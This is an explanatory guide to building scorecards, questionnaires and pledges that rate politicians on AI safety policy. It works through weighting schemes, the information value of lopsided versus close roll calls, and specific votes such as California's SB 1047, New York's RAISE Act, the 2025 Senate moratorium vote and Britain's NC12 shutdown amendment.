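# Designing candidate ratings and pledges on AI safety policy

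## What are candidate ratings and pledges, and what are they for?

Advocacy groups use candidate ratings and pledges to show where politicians stand on an issue and to press them to take a position. American groups have used them for decades on taxes, guns, the environment and civil liberties. Since 2024, groups that want stronger rules for advanced AI have begun using them too. Most of the bills these groups back concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The groups fear that such models could help someone make a biological weapon, attack infrastructure or escape their developers' control.

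### The instruments

A scorecard is a published table in which a group rates politicians on chosen items by its own standard. An item is one thing that earns or loses points, such as a vote, a sponsored bill, a signed letter or an answer to a question. Most American scorecards look back at what sitting legislators have done. End Citizens United (2026), which campaigns for campaign-finance reform, grades members of Congress on their votes, on procedural actions and on cosponsorship, which means adding one's name to another legislator's bill as a formal supporter. (The word has a second use: EPIC's *AI Legislation Scorecard* (2024) is a checklist for judging bills, and no politician appears in it.)

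Challengers usually have no such record, so groups send them a candidate questionnaire, a fixed set of policy questions that goes to everyone in a race. Common Cause (2020) paired a scorecard of every current member of Congress with a survey of all the candidates. The survey's stated aim was to get candidates on the record and help voters hold the winners to their answers.

Groups also use questionnaires to decide endorsements, which are public recommendations of a candidate. In its questionnaire, End Citizens United (2024) told candidates that it would weigh their answers alongside their past votes, statements and actions, and that it encouraged but did not require full agreement. An endorsement is therefore a loose guide to a candidate's views. Technology executives and investors fund Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate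 with candidates), to fight for lighter AI regulation. In May 2026 it endorsed three House Democrats who had all said that AI needs regulating, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC endorses three Dems* (2026).

A voter guide gives voters information about a race, often without recommending a candidate. The Center for Humane Technology's *AI Elections Voter Guide* (2026) lists five questions to ask a candidate and describes green, yellow and red answers to each, so that readers can do the grading themselves.

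A pledge is a candidate's signed, public promise to act in a stated way if elected. Candidates who sign the Cancer Promise of ACS CAN, the advocacy arm of the American Cancer Society, promise among other things to support annual increases in federal cancer research funding. The group writes the text and candidates can only sign or decline, whereas a questionnaire usually lets them explain, qualify or dodge. This makes a pledge easier to check against later votes, but also harder for candidates to agree to.

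### From a record to a grade

Suppose an AI safety group wants to grade Dana Ortiz, an invented member of the US House. The group first sets out the positions it will grade against. It wants outside audits of frontier models, and it opposes preemption (federal law blocking or overriding state laws on the same subject) unless Congress sets a national safety standard in exchange.

Next it picks three items from the session: a floor vote on removing a preemption clause from a spending bill, cosponsorship of an audit bill, and a letter asking House leaders to schedule AI legislation. For each item, it writes down which action counts as support and how it will treat an absence. Then it looks up the record and finds that Ortiz voted to remove the clause, never cosponsored the audit bill, and signed the letter.

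The group still has to turn this into a number. The table shows two ways of doing so.

| Item | What Ortiz did | Weighted percentage | Simple sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote to remove the preemption clause | Voted yes | 50 of 50 | +1 |
| Cosponsorship of the audit bill | Did not sign on | 0 of 30 | 0 |
| Letter to House leaders | Signed | 20 of 20 | +1 |
| Total | | 70 of 100 | +2, on a scale from −3 to +3 |

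If 70 to 79 earns a C and 80 to 89 a B, the weighted percentage gives Ortiz a C. The sum of +2 is five sixths of the way up its scale, or 83 percent, which is a B. The grades differ because the percentage scores failing to cosponsor the audit bill the same as openly opposing it, while the sum scores it halfway between support and opposition.

Some scorers change rules like this between editions. AJP Action (2026), which lobbies on US policy toward Palestine, used a weighted percentage in 2024 and a simple sum with negative points in 2026, so a member's two scores are not directly comparable. It also left three members ungraded because they took their seats after the scoring period, which is fairer than giving them zeros.

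Before publishing, a careful group sends the draft to Ortiz's office and corrects any mistakes. It then prints the grade with the three items it is based on, so a reader who cares only about preemption can ignore the rest.

Questionnaire answers need one more step, because someone has to judge the text. For its 2026 endorsements in Washington, D.C., the local campaign group Free DC wrote its scoring rubric before any answers arrived. Every committee member then scored every candidate, and the group averaged the results (*How candidates scored on our endorsement questionnaire*). Writing the rubric first matters because a committee that has already read the answers can unintentionally write one that favors the candidates it already likes.

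### Who reads a rating

ACLU of New Jersey's *How Your Elected Officials Are Voting on Key Legislation* (2026) gives the usual justification for a scorecard, which is that officials should earn recognition when they defend rights and face their constituents when they threaten those rights. This justification implies two audiences, voters and the officials themselves. Donors and activists are a third audience, and each of the three needs different things.

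A voter with a dozen races on the ballot needs a rating that takes seconds to read. Traffic lights and letter grades suit this voter, as does covering only a few topics. But these ratings are coarse, because every candidate who meets the threshold gets the same color.

A coarse rating can be useless to donors and activists, because many of their choices fall within a party primary where the candidates broadly agree. In June 2026 Alex Bores lost a Democratic primary for a New York seat in the House to Micah Lasher, a fellow state assemblymember. Bores had championed the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI developers. Lasher had cosponsored it, but WYSU (2026) reported that he did not attract the industry attacks that Bores did, which Bores put at more than $10 million. A scorecard with a single mark for supporting the RAISE Act would have scored both men the same. A donor choosing between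 them would have wanted to know who wrote the bill, who spent effort on it, and who would do so again in Congress. Showing those differences takes more items, extra credit for leadership and a finer scale. The *2025 Scorecard Methodology* from Club for Growth, which favors low taxes and small government, describes a score from 0 to 100 for "our members and the public", with an award for lawmakers who reach 90 both for the year and over their careers.

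A rating can change a legislator's vote only if the legislator knows beforehand that the group will score that vote, so many American groups send legislators' offices a "key vote" notice while a bill is pending. A table of ratings that first appears in October can still inform voters, but it can come months too late to change any votes in Congress.

There is some evidence that congressional offices watch how others label them on AI. For NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI*, published in June 2026, the journalist Anusha Mathur sorted members into "critical", "positive" and "mixed" and emailed each member the result. Democratic press staff sent her anxious messages, and she later moved about a dozen Democrats out of the "critical" category. Groups that can spend money and give endorsements, which Mathur could not, can presumably expect at least as much attention.

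### What AI safety groups want

Outside inspection of frontier models is a large part of the agenda. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the Frontier Act in July 2026. It would require audits of AI developers according to their size and allow a new under secretary of commerce to license independent organizations to assess them. The commerce secretary could suspend a company's AI development if there were an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). California's Senate Bill 813 requires a state agency to designate independent verification organizations for new frontier models, according to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026).

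Transparency rules require less. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, makes large developers disclose how they manage catastrophic risks. CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to Newsom's new AI safety guidelines* (2026) gives the law's threshold as the potential to contribute to 50 or more deaths, a release of chemical or biological weapons, or more than $1 billion in theft or damage.

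Some groups also want legal liability for harm. Australians for AI Safety's *Study reveals record-low public trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls for an AI Act that puts clear liability on developers and deployers, and for a public institute to test frontier models. Other groups also want limits on exporting advanced chips, which would slow rival states' access to computing power. The encyclopedia article *Public First Action* lists export controls among that group's aims. Two former congressmen, one from each party, founded the group in 2025 to counter Leading the Future.

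Safety groups and the industry's super PAC, Leading the Future, disagree most directly about preemption. Leading the Future wants to end what it regards as a patchwork of state rules. Safety groups generally want states to keep their powers until Congress passes a real federal standard. NOTUS reports that in 2025 the Senate overwhelmingly rejected a House Republican plan to block most state and local AI regulation for ten years.

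Some want AI development itself to stop or slow. In September 2026, Senator Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and renewed his call for a pause on advanced AI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* reports that popular video creators launched Team Human, a campaign for an international agreement to slow AI down, on October 3.

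These demands do not form a single program. Audits only make sense if companies go on building frontier models, while a ban is meant to keep them from going on to superintelligence. Center for AI Safety's *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* describes a current debate over whether to persuade developers to stop advancing capabilities or to make sure that the most responsible ones stay ahead. If Ortiz cosponsored the Frontier Act and opposed the Sanders bill, one group could give her an A and another an F without either making an error. Smaller choices raise the same problem. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have a federal standards agency write guidelines for tracking AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks without constant human supervision. Common Dreams' *Amid Urgent Demand for Oversight, Analysis Details 105 US Lawmakers Personally Invested* cites critics who think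 voluntary guidelines are too weak, so a scorer has to decide whether cosponsoring that bill earns any credit.

So every scorecard must first choose its standard, and that choice can determine the headline. Mathur concluded in June that views in Congress now largely track party lines. In September, Newsweek found that the issue does not divide neatly by party (*Newsweek Maps Congress on AI as Putin Aide Warns on Trade*, 2026). Newsweek scored several topics separately, including safety and regulation. The parties were far apart on data centers, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97 (a higher number means more enthusiasm for building), but closer on national security, where they averaged 4.4 and 3.9. The data center averages are a poor guide to support for frontier AI safety rules, since a legislator can oppose a data center because of noise and electricity bills without having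 any view on catastrophic risk.

### Why AI is hard to rate

Recorded votes on AI are scarce. Congress recessed in September 2026 until after the midterm elections without passing any of the safety bills then under discussion. According to NOTUS, some of the AI measures that had reached a vote produced margins such as 99–1 and 409–2, and a near-unanimous vote does little to distinguish politicians with different positions. Scorers therefore have to use weaker evidence, such as the letter in FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*, in which ten representatives from both parties asked for immediate action just before the recess.

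Candidates' positions are also unsettled. Reporters for Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) got no direct answers when they asked possible Democratic presidential candidates about the Sanders pause. In the race for governor of California, the Republican Steve Hilton told CalMatters that he was "very interested" in outside evaluation of AI developers but did not endorse it. A spokesperson for the Democrat Xavier Becerra promised "firm guardrails" but did not respond when asked whether Becerra would carry out the current governor's safety recommendations. Party is a partial guide to a candidate's position, since Mathur classed nearly 70 percent of Republicans as generally positive toward AI and nearly 60 percent of Democrats as generally critical. It would be a poor guide to Josh Hawley's position, though. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI*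 (2026) notes that this Republican senator, with a Democratic cosponsor, wants developers to give the government detailed information on frontier models before deployment.

Scorecards and questionnaires can also go out of date quickly. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a California bill that required a "kill switch", a means of shutting a model down in an emergency. In September 2026, he ordered state agencies to draft recommendations for one. A scorecard based on the veto would put him on the opposite side from one based on the order. That same month, after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning about extinction, likely presidential contenders were "rushing" to show that they took the danger seriously, according to Boston 25 News' *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals*. A questionnaire written that spring would have missed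 most of what they were responding to.

### AI ratings and pledges since 2024

- August–September 2024: Center for AI Policy's *Campaign AI Scorecard* (2024) gives US campaigns a red, yellow or green light according to what their websites contain on AI.
- October 30, 2024: Center for AI Policy (2024) endorses two congressional candidates after a pilot questionnaire on AI safety.
- April 30, 2025: Australians for AI Safety compares parties and independents on two policies before a federal election.
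- January 2026: Zephaniah Roe scores statements by members of Congress on highly capable AI in *What Washington Says About AGI*.
- February 2026: Public First Action, newly backed by the AI company Anthropic, announces a questionnaire for federal and state candidates, as reported in Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate*.
- June 2026: NOTUS sorts 256 members of Congress by their attitude to AI.
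- 2026, before the midterms: the Center for Humane Technology issues its voter guide.
- September 30, 2026: Newsweek's scorecard covers all 537 members of Congress.
- October 7, 2026: Guardrails Action threatens "active, mobilized opposition" to politicians who will not commit to safety regulation, according to Gold (2026), in *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*.
- November 19, 2026: Amram (2026), in *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?*, announces letter grades for members of Congress on how seriously they take catastrophic risk.

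## Which recorded votes on AI are worth scoring?

A roll call, which the British Parliament calls a division, is a vote in which clerks record each legislator's choice by name. It is the strongest evidence a scorecard can use, because the legislator acted in public on a text anyone can read. But there have been few roll calls on AI so far, and many of them are poor evidence of what a legislator thinks about frontier models.

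The federal voting record on AI is especially thin. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2025) listed dozens of active bills in December 2025. Congress had enacted one of them, the Take It Down Act, and most of the others had not moved past introduction.

### The inventory

The table lists the votes that a scorer in the United States or Britain would probably consider first. The last column shows how evenly the chamber split, from 0 (all votes on one side) to 1 (an even split).

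| Date | Chamber and question | Yes–no | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | California Assembly: pass SB 1047, with safety duties for developers of the largest models | 48–16 | 0.81 |
| August 2024 | California Senate: final vote on SB 1047 | 30–9 | 0.78 |
| April 28, 2025 | US House: pass the Take It Down Act, on intimate images | 409–2 | 0.04 |
| May 22, 2025 | US House: pass a budget bill containing a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws | 215–214 | 1.00 |
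| June 2025 | New York Senate: pass the RAISE Act | 58–1 | 0.12 |
| June 2025 | New York Assembly: pass the RAISE Act | 119–22 | 0.62 |
| July 1, 2025 | US Senate: strike the moratorium from the budget bill | 99–1 | 0.08 |
| October 2025 | US Senate: pass a defense bill containing a limit on AI chip exports | 77–20 | 0.73 |
| January 2026 | US House: extend export controls to the remote use of chips | 369–22 | 0.31 |
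| March 2026 | House of Lords: criminalize supplying AI chatbots that promote terrorism | 203–148 | 0.98 |

The state votes come closest to showing what safety groups want to know. A yes vote on SB 1047 supported binding safety duties for the companies that train the largest models. In May 2024 the California Senate passed an earlier version 32–1. By August the bill's author had softened it, but companies and some members of Congress were publicly campaigning against it, and the Senate passed the final version 30–9. A scorer should normally use the last vote in each chamber, when members know the political consequences of voting yes.

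In June 2025, legislators voted on a stricter version of the RAISE Act than the one that became law, because Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing. A yes vote is therefore evidence of support for the stricter version, and a scorer should note this beside the vote and link to that version.

Votes on bills of different strictness are more useful together than separately. Each vote has what political scientists call a cutpoint, the position on a policy scale at which a legislator would switch sides. SB 1047 has a cutpoint further toward strict regulation than SB 53, California's later disclosure law. A legislator who opposed SB 1047 and supported SB 53 accepts transparency rules but probably not heavier duties. A vote on SB 813, which concerns independent verification of models, would test support for a different part of the agenda, so a scorer should not treat a yes on it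 as a repeat of a yes on SB 53.

A yes vote on chip export controls is weak evidence of a member's views on other AI safety policies. Many members support the controls because they want to keep China behind, and they may have no view on whether American developers need audits. A group that wants export controls for their own sake can score these votes, but it should show them separately.

The Take It Down Act has almost nothing to do with frontier AI. According to Steptoe, it criminalizes publishing sexual images of people without their consent and makes platforms remove them within 48 hours. Republicans voted for it 207–2 and Democrats 202–0, according to House Republican Cloakroom's *Monday, April 28th, 2025* (2025). A yes vote shows that a member opposes the abuse of intimate images, which nearly every member does.

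### How much one vote can separate

Separating power is how well an item distinguishes politicians with different positions. Information theory offers a simple upper limit on it. If a share *p* of those voting said yes, the average information in one member's vote, in bits, is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so learning how a senator voted in a 50–50 split gives 1 bit. In a 99–1 vote, learning that a senator voted yes gives only log₂(100/99), or 0.0145 bits. Learning that a senator cast the lone no gives log₂(100), or 6.64 bits, but this is true of only one senator in a hundred. The average is 0.99 × 0.0145 + 0.01 × 6.64, or about 0.08 bits per senator. The same calculation for a 409–2 vote gives about 0.04 bits per member.

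A close vote distinguishes between more pairs of senators than a lopsided one does. A Senate of 100 contains 4,950 pairs. A 50–50 vote puts the two members on opposite sides in 2,500 of them, about half. A 99–1 vote does so in 99, or 2 percent, and every one of those pairs includes the same dissenter. A scorer would need more than twelve 99–1 votes, with different dissenters, to collect as much information as one even split provides.

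A vote that carries many bits isn't necessarily useful, though. Minutes after the moratorium vote, the Senate rejected an amendment on wind and solar facilities by 47–53. That result carries 0.997 bits, but Senate Press Gallery's *Tuesday, July 1, 2025* (2025) marks it "Party line", so a voter who already knows each senator's party learns nothing from it. A scorecard adds only the information that party doesn't already provide, so a scorer should count the split inside each party as well as in the whole chamber.

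The votes in the two state lower houses are useful to score because they divided members of the same party. Democrats held 62 of the 80 seats in the California Assembly in 2024, so at least 14 of them did not vote for SB 1047, even if no Republican voted for it. In the New York Assembly, 119 members voted for the RAISE Act, and Democrats held only 103 of the 150 seats, so at least 16 Republicans voted for it.

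### Why the Senate voted 99–1

The moratorium vote is the best-known AI vote in Congress and the one an American scorer is most likely to use, but its history shows why a yes vote is such weak evidence.

The Senate Commerce Committee released its version of the moratorium on June 5, 2025, as part of the Republican budget bill. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* reports that the text tied the ten-year period to $500 million in new broadband money. Ted Cruz, the committee's chair, championed it. *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025) reports that he and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed over the last weekend of June on a softer version with a shorter duration. It exempted some kinds of state law, but critics thought it would still weaken any state rule that placed an "undue or disproportionate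 burden" on AI systems.

This deal seems to have had a real chance. Andrews, in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*, reports that it had momentum until Blackburn backed out during the voting session and joined the Democrats. She and Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the committee, then proposed an amendment to remove the moratorium altogether. The vote began at about 4:09 a.m., and by 4:24 the Senate had adopted the amendment. Republicans voted 52–1 in favor, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed, and the Democrats and their independent allies voted 47–0.

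Cruz voted to remove the ban on state AI laws, but he plainly had not changed his mind about it. PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* reports that before the vote he withdrew the compromise and blamed its collapse on many opponents, including China and a teachers' union leader.

Senators like him probably voted yes for several reasons. With the compromise gone, only the harsher version was left. Some Republicans had never liked the moratorium, because their own states had AI laws they valued or because it put popular internet grants at risk, according to Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025). Republican governors, attorneys general and state legislators had opposed it too. Once Blackburn had switched sides, the amendment was going to pass, so a senator who still wanted the moratorium could not save it by voting no. He would only have gone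 on record against officials of his own party at home.

Tillis's vote is as hard to interpret as Cruz's. Tillis opposed the wider budget bill, and his vote doesn't show that he wanted the moratorium more than Cruz, its author, did. But a scorecard that gives a point for each yes would rank Cruz level with Cantwell and put Tillis alone at the bottom of the Senate. No cutpoint on a scale from light to strict regulation would put Cruz and Cantwell on one side and Tillis on the other.

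A senator could also vote yes because the moratorium blocked state laws with nothing in their place, and still support overriding those laws once Congress had written its own rules. In the committee Democrats' statement, *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Cantwell praised the result partly because it left room for "a new federal framework" on AI.

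The vote had consequences, and a scorecard can describe it for readers who remember it, but it should carry few or no points. The negotiations the weekend before are better evidence of where Blackburn and Cruz stood, though they produced no roll call.

### Large bills, procedure and absences

The House had already voted on the moratorium in May 2025, but only as part of the budget bill, which passed 215–214. Every Democrat who voted opposed it. Members were also voting on taxes, Medicaid and the rest of the president's domestic program, so the vote is weak evidence of their views on AI. Otherwise, the nearly even split and the moratorium's direct effect on state AI laws would make it an ideal vote to score. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted yes but said afterward that she had not known about the AI clause and would have voted no if she had. It would be wrong to score her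 as a supporter of preemption, and scoring the Democrats as opponents based on this vote alone would be a guess.

Votes on annual defense bills are also hard to score because the bills cover so many subjects. In October 2025, the Senate voted 77–20 to pass its version, which included a clause giving American buyers priority over buyers in China for advanced AI chips. Senators could have voted no for many reasons, from military spending to foreign policy. Negotiators later dropped the clause from the final bill and kept out a preemption clause that House Republican leaders had wanted to add, but they did this in private talks that left no votes to score. For a large bill, the usable vote is one on an amendment that only adds or removes the AI clause.

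Few members of the public follow votes on an amendment, and its text can be removed a week later. A vote on final passage is easier to explain to voters and more likely to change the law. It is usually the better vote to score when a bill deals only with AI, but for a broader bill, a scorer should look for an amendment on AI.

Procedural votes can matter as much as votes on the policy itself. In the US Senate, tabling an amendment kills it, so a vote to table an audit requirement is a vote against it. Votes on the rule for a House debate are harder to interpret. They can decide whether an AI amendment reaches the floor, but members of the majority are under strong pressure to support their leaders on these votes whatever the subject. A group that scores a procedural vote should explain to readers what the motion would have done.

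Procedure also determines which votes are available to score. The House passed the Take It Down Act under suspension of the rules, a fast track that requires a two-thirds majority. Leaders mainly use it for bills they expect to pass easily, so tallies tend to be lopsided. But just before that vote, the House used the same fast track for safety standards on lithium-ion batteries, and Republicans split 163–42. The battery vote carries 0.48 bits, about eleven times as much as the Take It Down Act vote. The House passed five other technology bills by voice vote that night, according to Communications Daily's *House Passes Take It Down Act, 5 Other Tech and Telecom Bills* (2025). A scorer cannot use voice votes because they don't record how each member voted.

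A scorecard also needs a rule for absences, and the right rule depends on the chamber. Derek Tran, a California Democrat, is not listed among the yes votes on the Take It Down Act because his voting card failed. In *Personal Explanation*, Tran (2025) told the House that he would have voted yes. He dated the vote April 29, one day late, but gave the correct roll call number, which is a good reason to match records by number. A fair scorecard would print "absent, said he would have voted yes" and exclude the vote from both his points and his possible points.

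The same rule would be too lenient in California. A bill there needs a majority of all the seats in a chamber, 41 of 80 in the Assembly, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. About fifteen members did not vote on SB 1047. Some may have been ill or traveling, but not voting also lets a member withhold support without offending the bill's backers. A scorer could give no points to a member who skipped the vote but voted on other bills that day, and excuse one who was away.

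### Britain and amendment NC12

In the House of Commons, party managers called whips tell MPs how to vote in most divisions (recorded votes), so even a tally that looks well balanced can reflect little more than the size of the parties. The harder problem is that MPs have had few votes on AI safety.

They came nearest with New Clause 12 (NC12), a proposed addition to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The Labour MP Alex Sobel tabled it on March 18, 2026, with input from ControlAI, a group that campaigns to prevent superintelligent AI. It had 11 cosponsors from the Labour, Conservative and Plaid Cymru parties, according to a post by lgonza and a co-author, who disclose a potential conflict of interest because both belong to a community that works with ControlAI.

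NC12 would have allowed the government to take "last-resort" powers to order the shutdown of a data center or an AI system running in one. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) reproduces the full text. Before using the powers, the minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that important network systems had been compromised, that an AI system had caused or contributed to this, and that the result posed a catastrophic risk. The clause defined such a risk as a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure, serious damage to national security or severe large-scale harm to human life. The minister would have had to report to Parliament within seven days, and a company could have gone to the High Court for relief. The clause would also have required a report every six months on the causes of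 such emergencies, including systems "described as 'superintelligent AI'".

A yes vote would have been strong evidence of concern about catastrophic risk, but a no vote would have been harder to interpret. An MP might have wanted a shutdown power but objected to the broad definition of an AI system, which covers nearly any software that makes predictions or recommendations.

MPs never had to choose. On June 16, 2026, the Commons debated NC12 as one of a large group of amendments. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists the three that went to a vote:

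- a strategy to reduce dependence on foreign technology, which MPs rejected 77–255
- a register of foreign powers that threaten British networks, rejected 151–258
- limits on sharing information with countries that cannot guarantee a fair trial, rejected 162–246

The bill then passed its final Commons reading without a recorded vote. Another amendment in the group would have required technical details of incidents involving machine learning to go to the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, within 72 hours, but it did not reach a vote either.

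The foreign powers vote is a poor stand-in, even though it concerned the same bill on the same day and carries 0.95 bits, because it was about hostile states and the amendment came from the Conservative front bench. Beyond the Vote's *Division No. 25* (2026) also counts 238 MPs who did not vote, many more than the 151 who voted for it. Ministers travel, and whips excuse members in pairs from opposing parties so that their absences cancel out. Scoring all 238 as opponents would therefore treat scheduling conflicts as policy positions.

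In September, the Liberal Democrat Tim Clement-Jones proposed a similar shutdown amendment in the House of Lords. The government rejected it, arguing that blocking a dangerous model inside Britain would achieve little if people could still use or build it elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which relays BBC reporting. On October 19 ministers tabled their own amendment on learning from AI cyber incidents, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes a much broader new government clause that month, including wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. An MP who opposed NC12 and supported the government's clause could not fairly be called hostile to AI regulation.

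In March 2026 the House of Lords backed an amendment by Beeban Kidron, an online safety campaigner, to make it a crime to supply a chatbot that promotes terrorism or that nobody has assessed for that risk. The vote was 203–148, according to De Wolfe's *Lords vote will make it illegal to supply AI chatbots that promote*. The minister, David Hanson, objected that the offense required neither intent nor knowledge, and peers also supported a government alternative that gave ministers power to change online safety law. Peers who voted against Kidron's amendment may therefore have preferred the government's alternative.

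Peers' votes can't be used to rate candidates, because peers don't stand for election, but they can lead to useful votes by MPs. When the Lords add a provision that the government opposes to a bill, ministers usually have to ask MPs to remove it, often in a division. A group that wants MPs on record about shutdown powers should watch for that stage.

### Bills that pair safety rules with preemption

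The votes that matter most to safety groups may be the hardest to score, because one bill can combine safety rules with preemption of state laws. In June 2026, a Republican and a Democrat in the House introduced a bill that would set some national safety guidelines for AI and stop states from regulating AI developers, according to NOTUS. Blackburn, who led the fight to strike the moratorium, has a federal framework bill that also combines the two. Anyone who had scored her vote in the 99–1 tally as opposition to preemption would have to explain why her own bill includes it.

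If the House bill reaches the floor, a member who wants as little regulation as possible might vote yes, because one light national standard is easier on companies than fifty state ones. A member who fears catastrophic risk might also vote yes, because federal rules would bind developers in states that have none. Another member with the same fear might vote no, because the guidelines require less than New York and California already do. The yes side would then contain members from both ends of the scale, and the no side might too, so no choice of points for this vote can separate them.

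Safety groups would disagree as well. One group may think any enforceable federal rule is worth the loss of state laws, since Congress rarely gets a second chance. Another may think states are the only governments likely to act and a weak federal law would block further regulation for years. Both positions are reasonable, but they would lead the groups to score the same vote in opposite ways.

A group can avoid this problem by settling the terms of the trade before the vote. In the earlier example of Dana Ortiz, the invented group opposed preemption "unless Congress sets a national safety standard in exchange". That wording is too loose for scoring, because almost any bill will contain something its sponsors call a standard. The group could say it will accept preemption only if the federal rules are mandatory, cover catastrophic risks, give a named agency the power to enforce them, and block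 only state laws on those same risks. It can then compare a bill with these terms and tell congressional offices how it will score a yes vote.

A bill can be scored if it meets the terms or misses them by a wide margin. Michael Baumgartner's American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act, listed in Steptoe's tracker, would probably miss them. It would combine a national plan for AI leadership with a temporary moratorium on certain state laws, and the tracker's summary includes no safety duties in return.

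When a bill mixes provisions that a group supports and opposes, votes on amendments are better evidence of a legislator's position than the vote on final passage. A vote on removing the preemption section shows where a legislator stands on preemption, and a vote on making the guidelines mandatory shows where they stand on binding rules. A scorecard can score those votes and list the final vote without scoring it. If leaders allow no amendments, I expect most groups to feel pressure to score final passage anyway, since members and donors will ask about it. It is better to leave it unscored and explain why than to decide which vote counts as favorable after seeing who voted which way.

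### A test for including a vote

A vote should meet four conditions before it earns points. First, the text should change what developers of frontier models must do or who may regulate them. Second, the vote should separate members. A reasonable minimum is a tenth of those voting on the losing side, which gives 0.47 bits of information, and a visible split inside at least one party. Third, the right vote should be clear enough for the group to announce it in advance. Fourth, the result should have had a real consequence, such as sending a bill to the governor or keeping a clause out of law. The one-tenth threshold is a judgment, and a group might lower it for a vote that splits one party badly.

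| Vote | Relevant to frontier AI | Separates members | Clear direction | Real consequence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Senate, strike the moratorium, 99–1 | Yes, since it protected state AI laws | No | No, since the moratorium's author voted yes | Yes | Describe it, no points |
| US House, Take It Down Act, 409–2 | No | No | Yes, but on another subject | Yes | Leave out |
| California Assembly, SB 1047, 48–16 | Yes | Yes, including among Democrats | Yes | Yes, although the governor vetoed it | Score it |
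| House of Lords, chatbots and terrorism, 203–148 | Partly | Yes | Partly, since peers had an alternative | Yes, but peers face no voters | Leave out, watch the Commons |

None of the federal votes in the inventory meets all four conditions. The House vote on remote access to chips comes closest, but only 22 of 391 members voted no.

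## What can be scored when there are few votes?

No federal vote on AI so far is a good enough basis for a scorecard on its own, so anyone rating Congress also has to use what members do between votes, such as writing and cosponsoring bills, sending letters to cabinet secretaries and posting about superintelligence on X. These actions take very different amounts of effort, and effort is a sensible first guide to how much weight each should get, because few members spend months on something they don't care about.

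The table runs from the most costly action to the least.

| Action | What it shows | Who has the chance | How to treat everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a bill | Priority, and how strict the member wants to be | Any member, though few bills from the minority party advance | Extra credit for authors, no penalty for others |
| Moving an amendment | Willingness to make colleagues choose | Depends on the chamber's rules and leaders | Extra credit only |
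| Voting in committee | A position on a specific text | Committee members | Leave the item out |
| Cosponsoring | Agreement with a text | Members of the chamber that has the bill | Leave it out for the other chamber |
| Signing a letter | Agreement with a request | Whoever the organizers asked | No penalty unless the letter was open to all |
| Speaking in a hearing | Interest, and sometimes a position | Mostly committee members | Leave it out |
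| Posting a statement | A declared position | Everyone | Mark silence as unknown |

The last column extends the rule for excused absences, so an item doesn't count for or against a member who had no chance to act. If it counted as a failure, the item would mostly measure which committees members sit on.

### What each action is worth

Writing a bill takes staff time and negotiation, and it ties the author's name to the subject. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft on AI in June 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), and introduced the Frontier Act a month later. But authorship is better evidence that a legislator cares about AI than that they favor strict rules. Josh Gottheimer, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, is an author of the Stop Rogue AI Act, whose voluntary guidelines critics find too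 weak. A group should judge the text first and give the author extra credit only if the text meets its standard.

The group should also wait for a bill's text before scoring it. In mid-September 2026, WLRN listed the AI Kill Switch Act among the bills already before Congress. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, had introduced it in July to require developers of advanced systems to maintain a way to shut them down. Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence was still only an announcement with a summary, which a scorer can't confidently check against the group's standard.

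An amendment takes less drafting than a bill, but it can force colleagues to take a side, which they may resent. Alex Sobel and the 11 cosponsors of NC12 deserve credit for it even though it never reached a vote, but other MPs shouldn't lose points. In the US House, the majority's leaders largely control which amendments reach the floor, so a minority member who has moved none may not have had the chance.

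Committee votes are nearly as good evidence as floor votes, but few members get to cast them. In December 2025, a House subcommittee advanced more than a dozen bills on online harms to children, some about AI chatbots (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The majority party also decides what a committee votes on. Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 midterms, so from January 2027 a scorer can hold Democratic chairs responsible for AI bills that never get a hearing. Fights over committee jurisdiction are poor evidence of members' views on AI policy, though. Some incoming committee leaders lobbied against a special House panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

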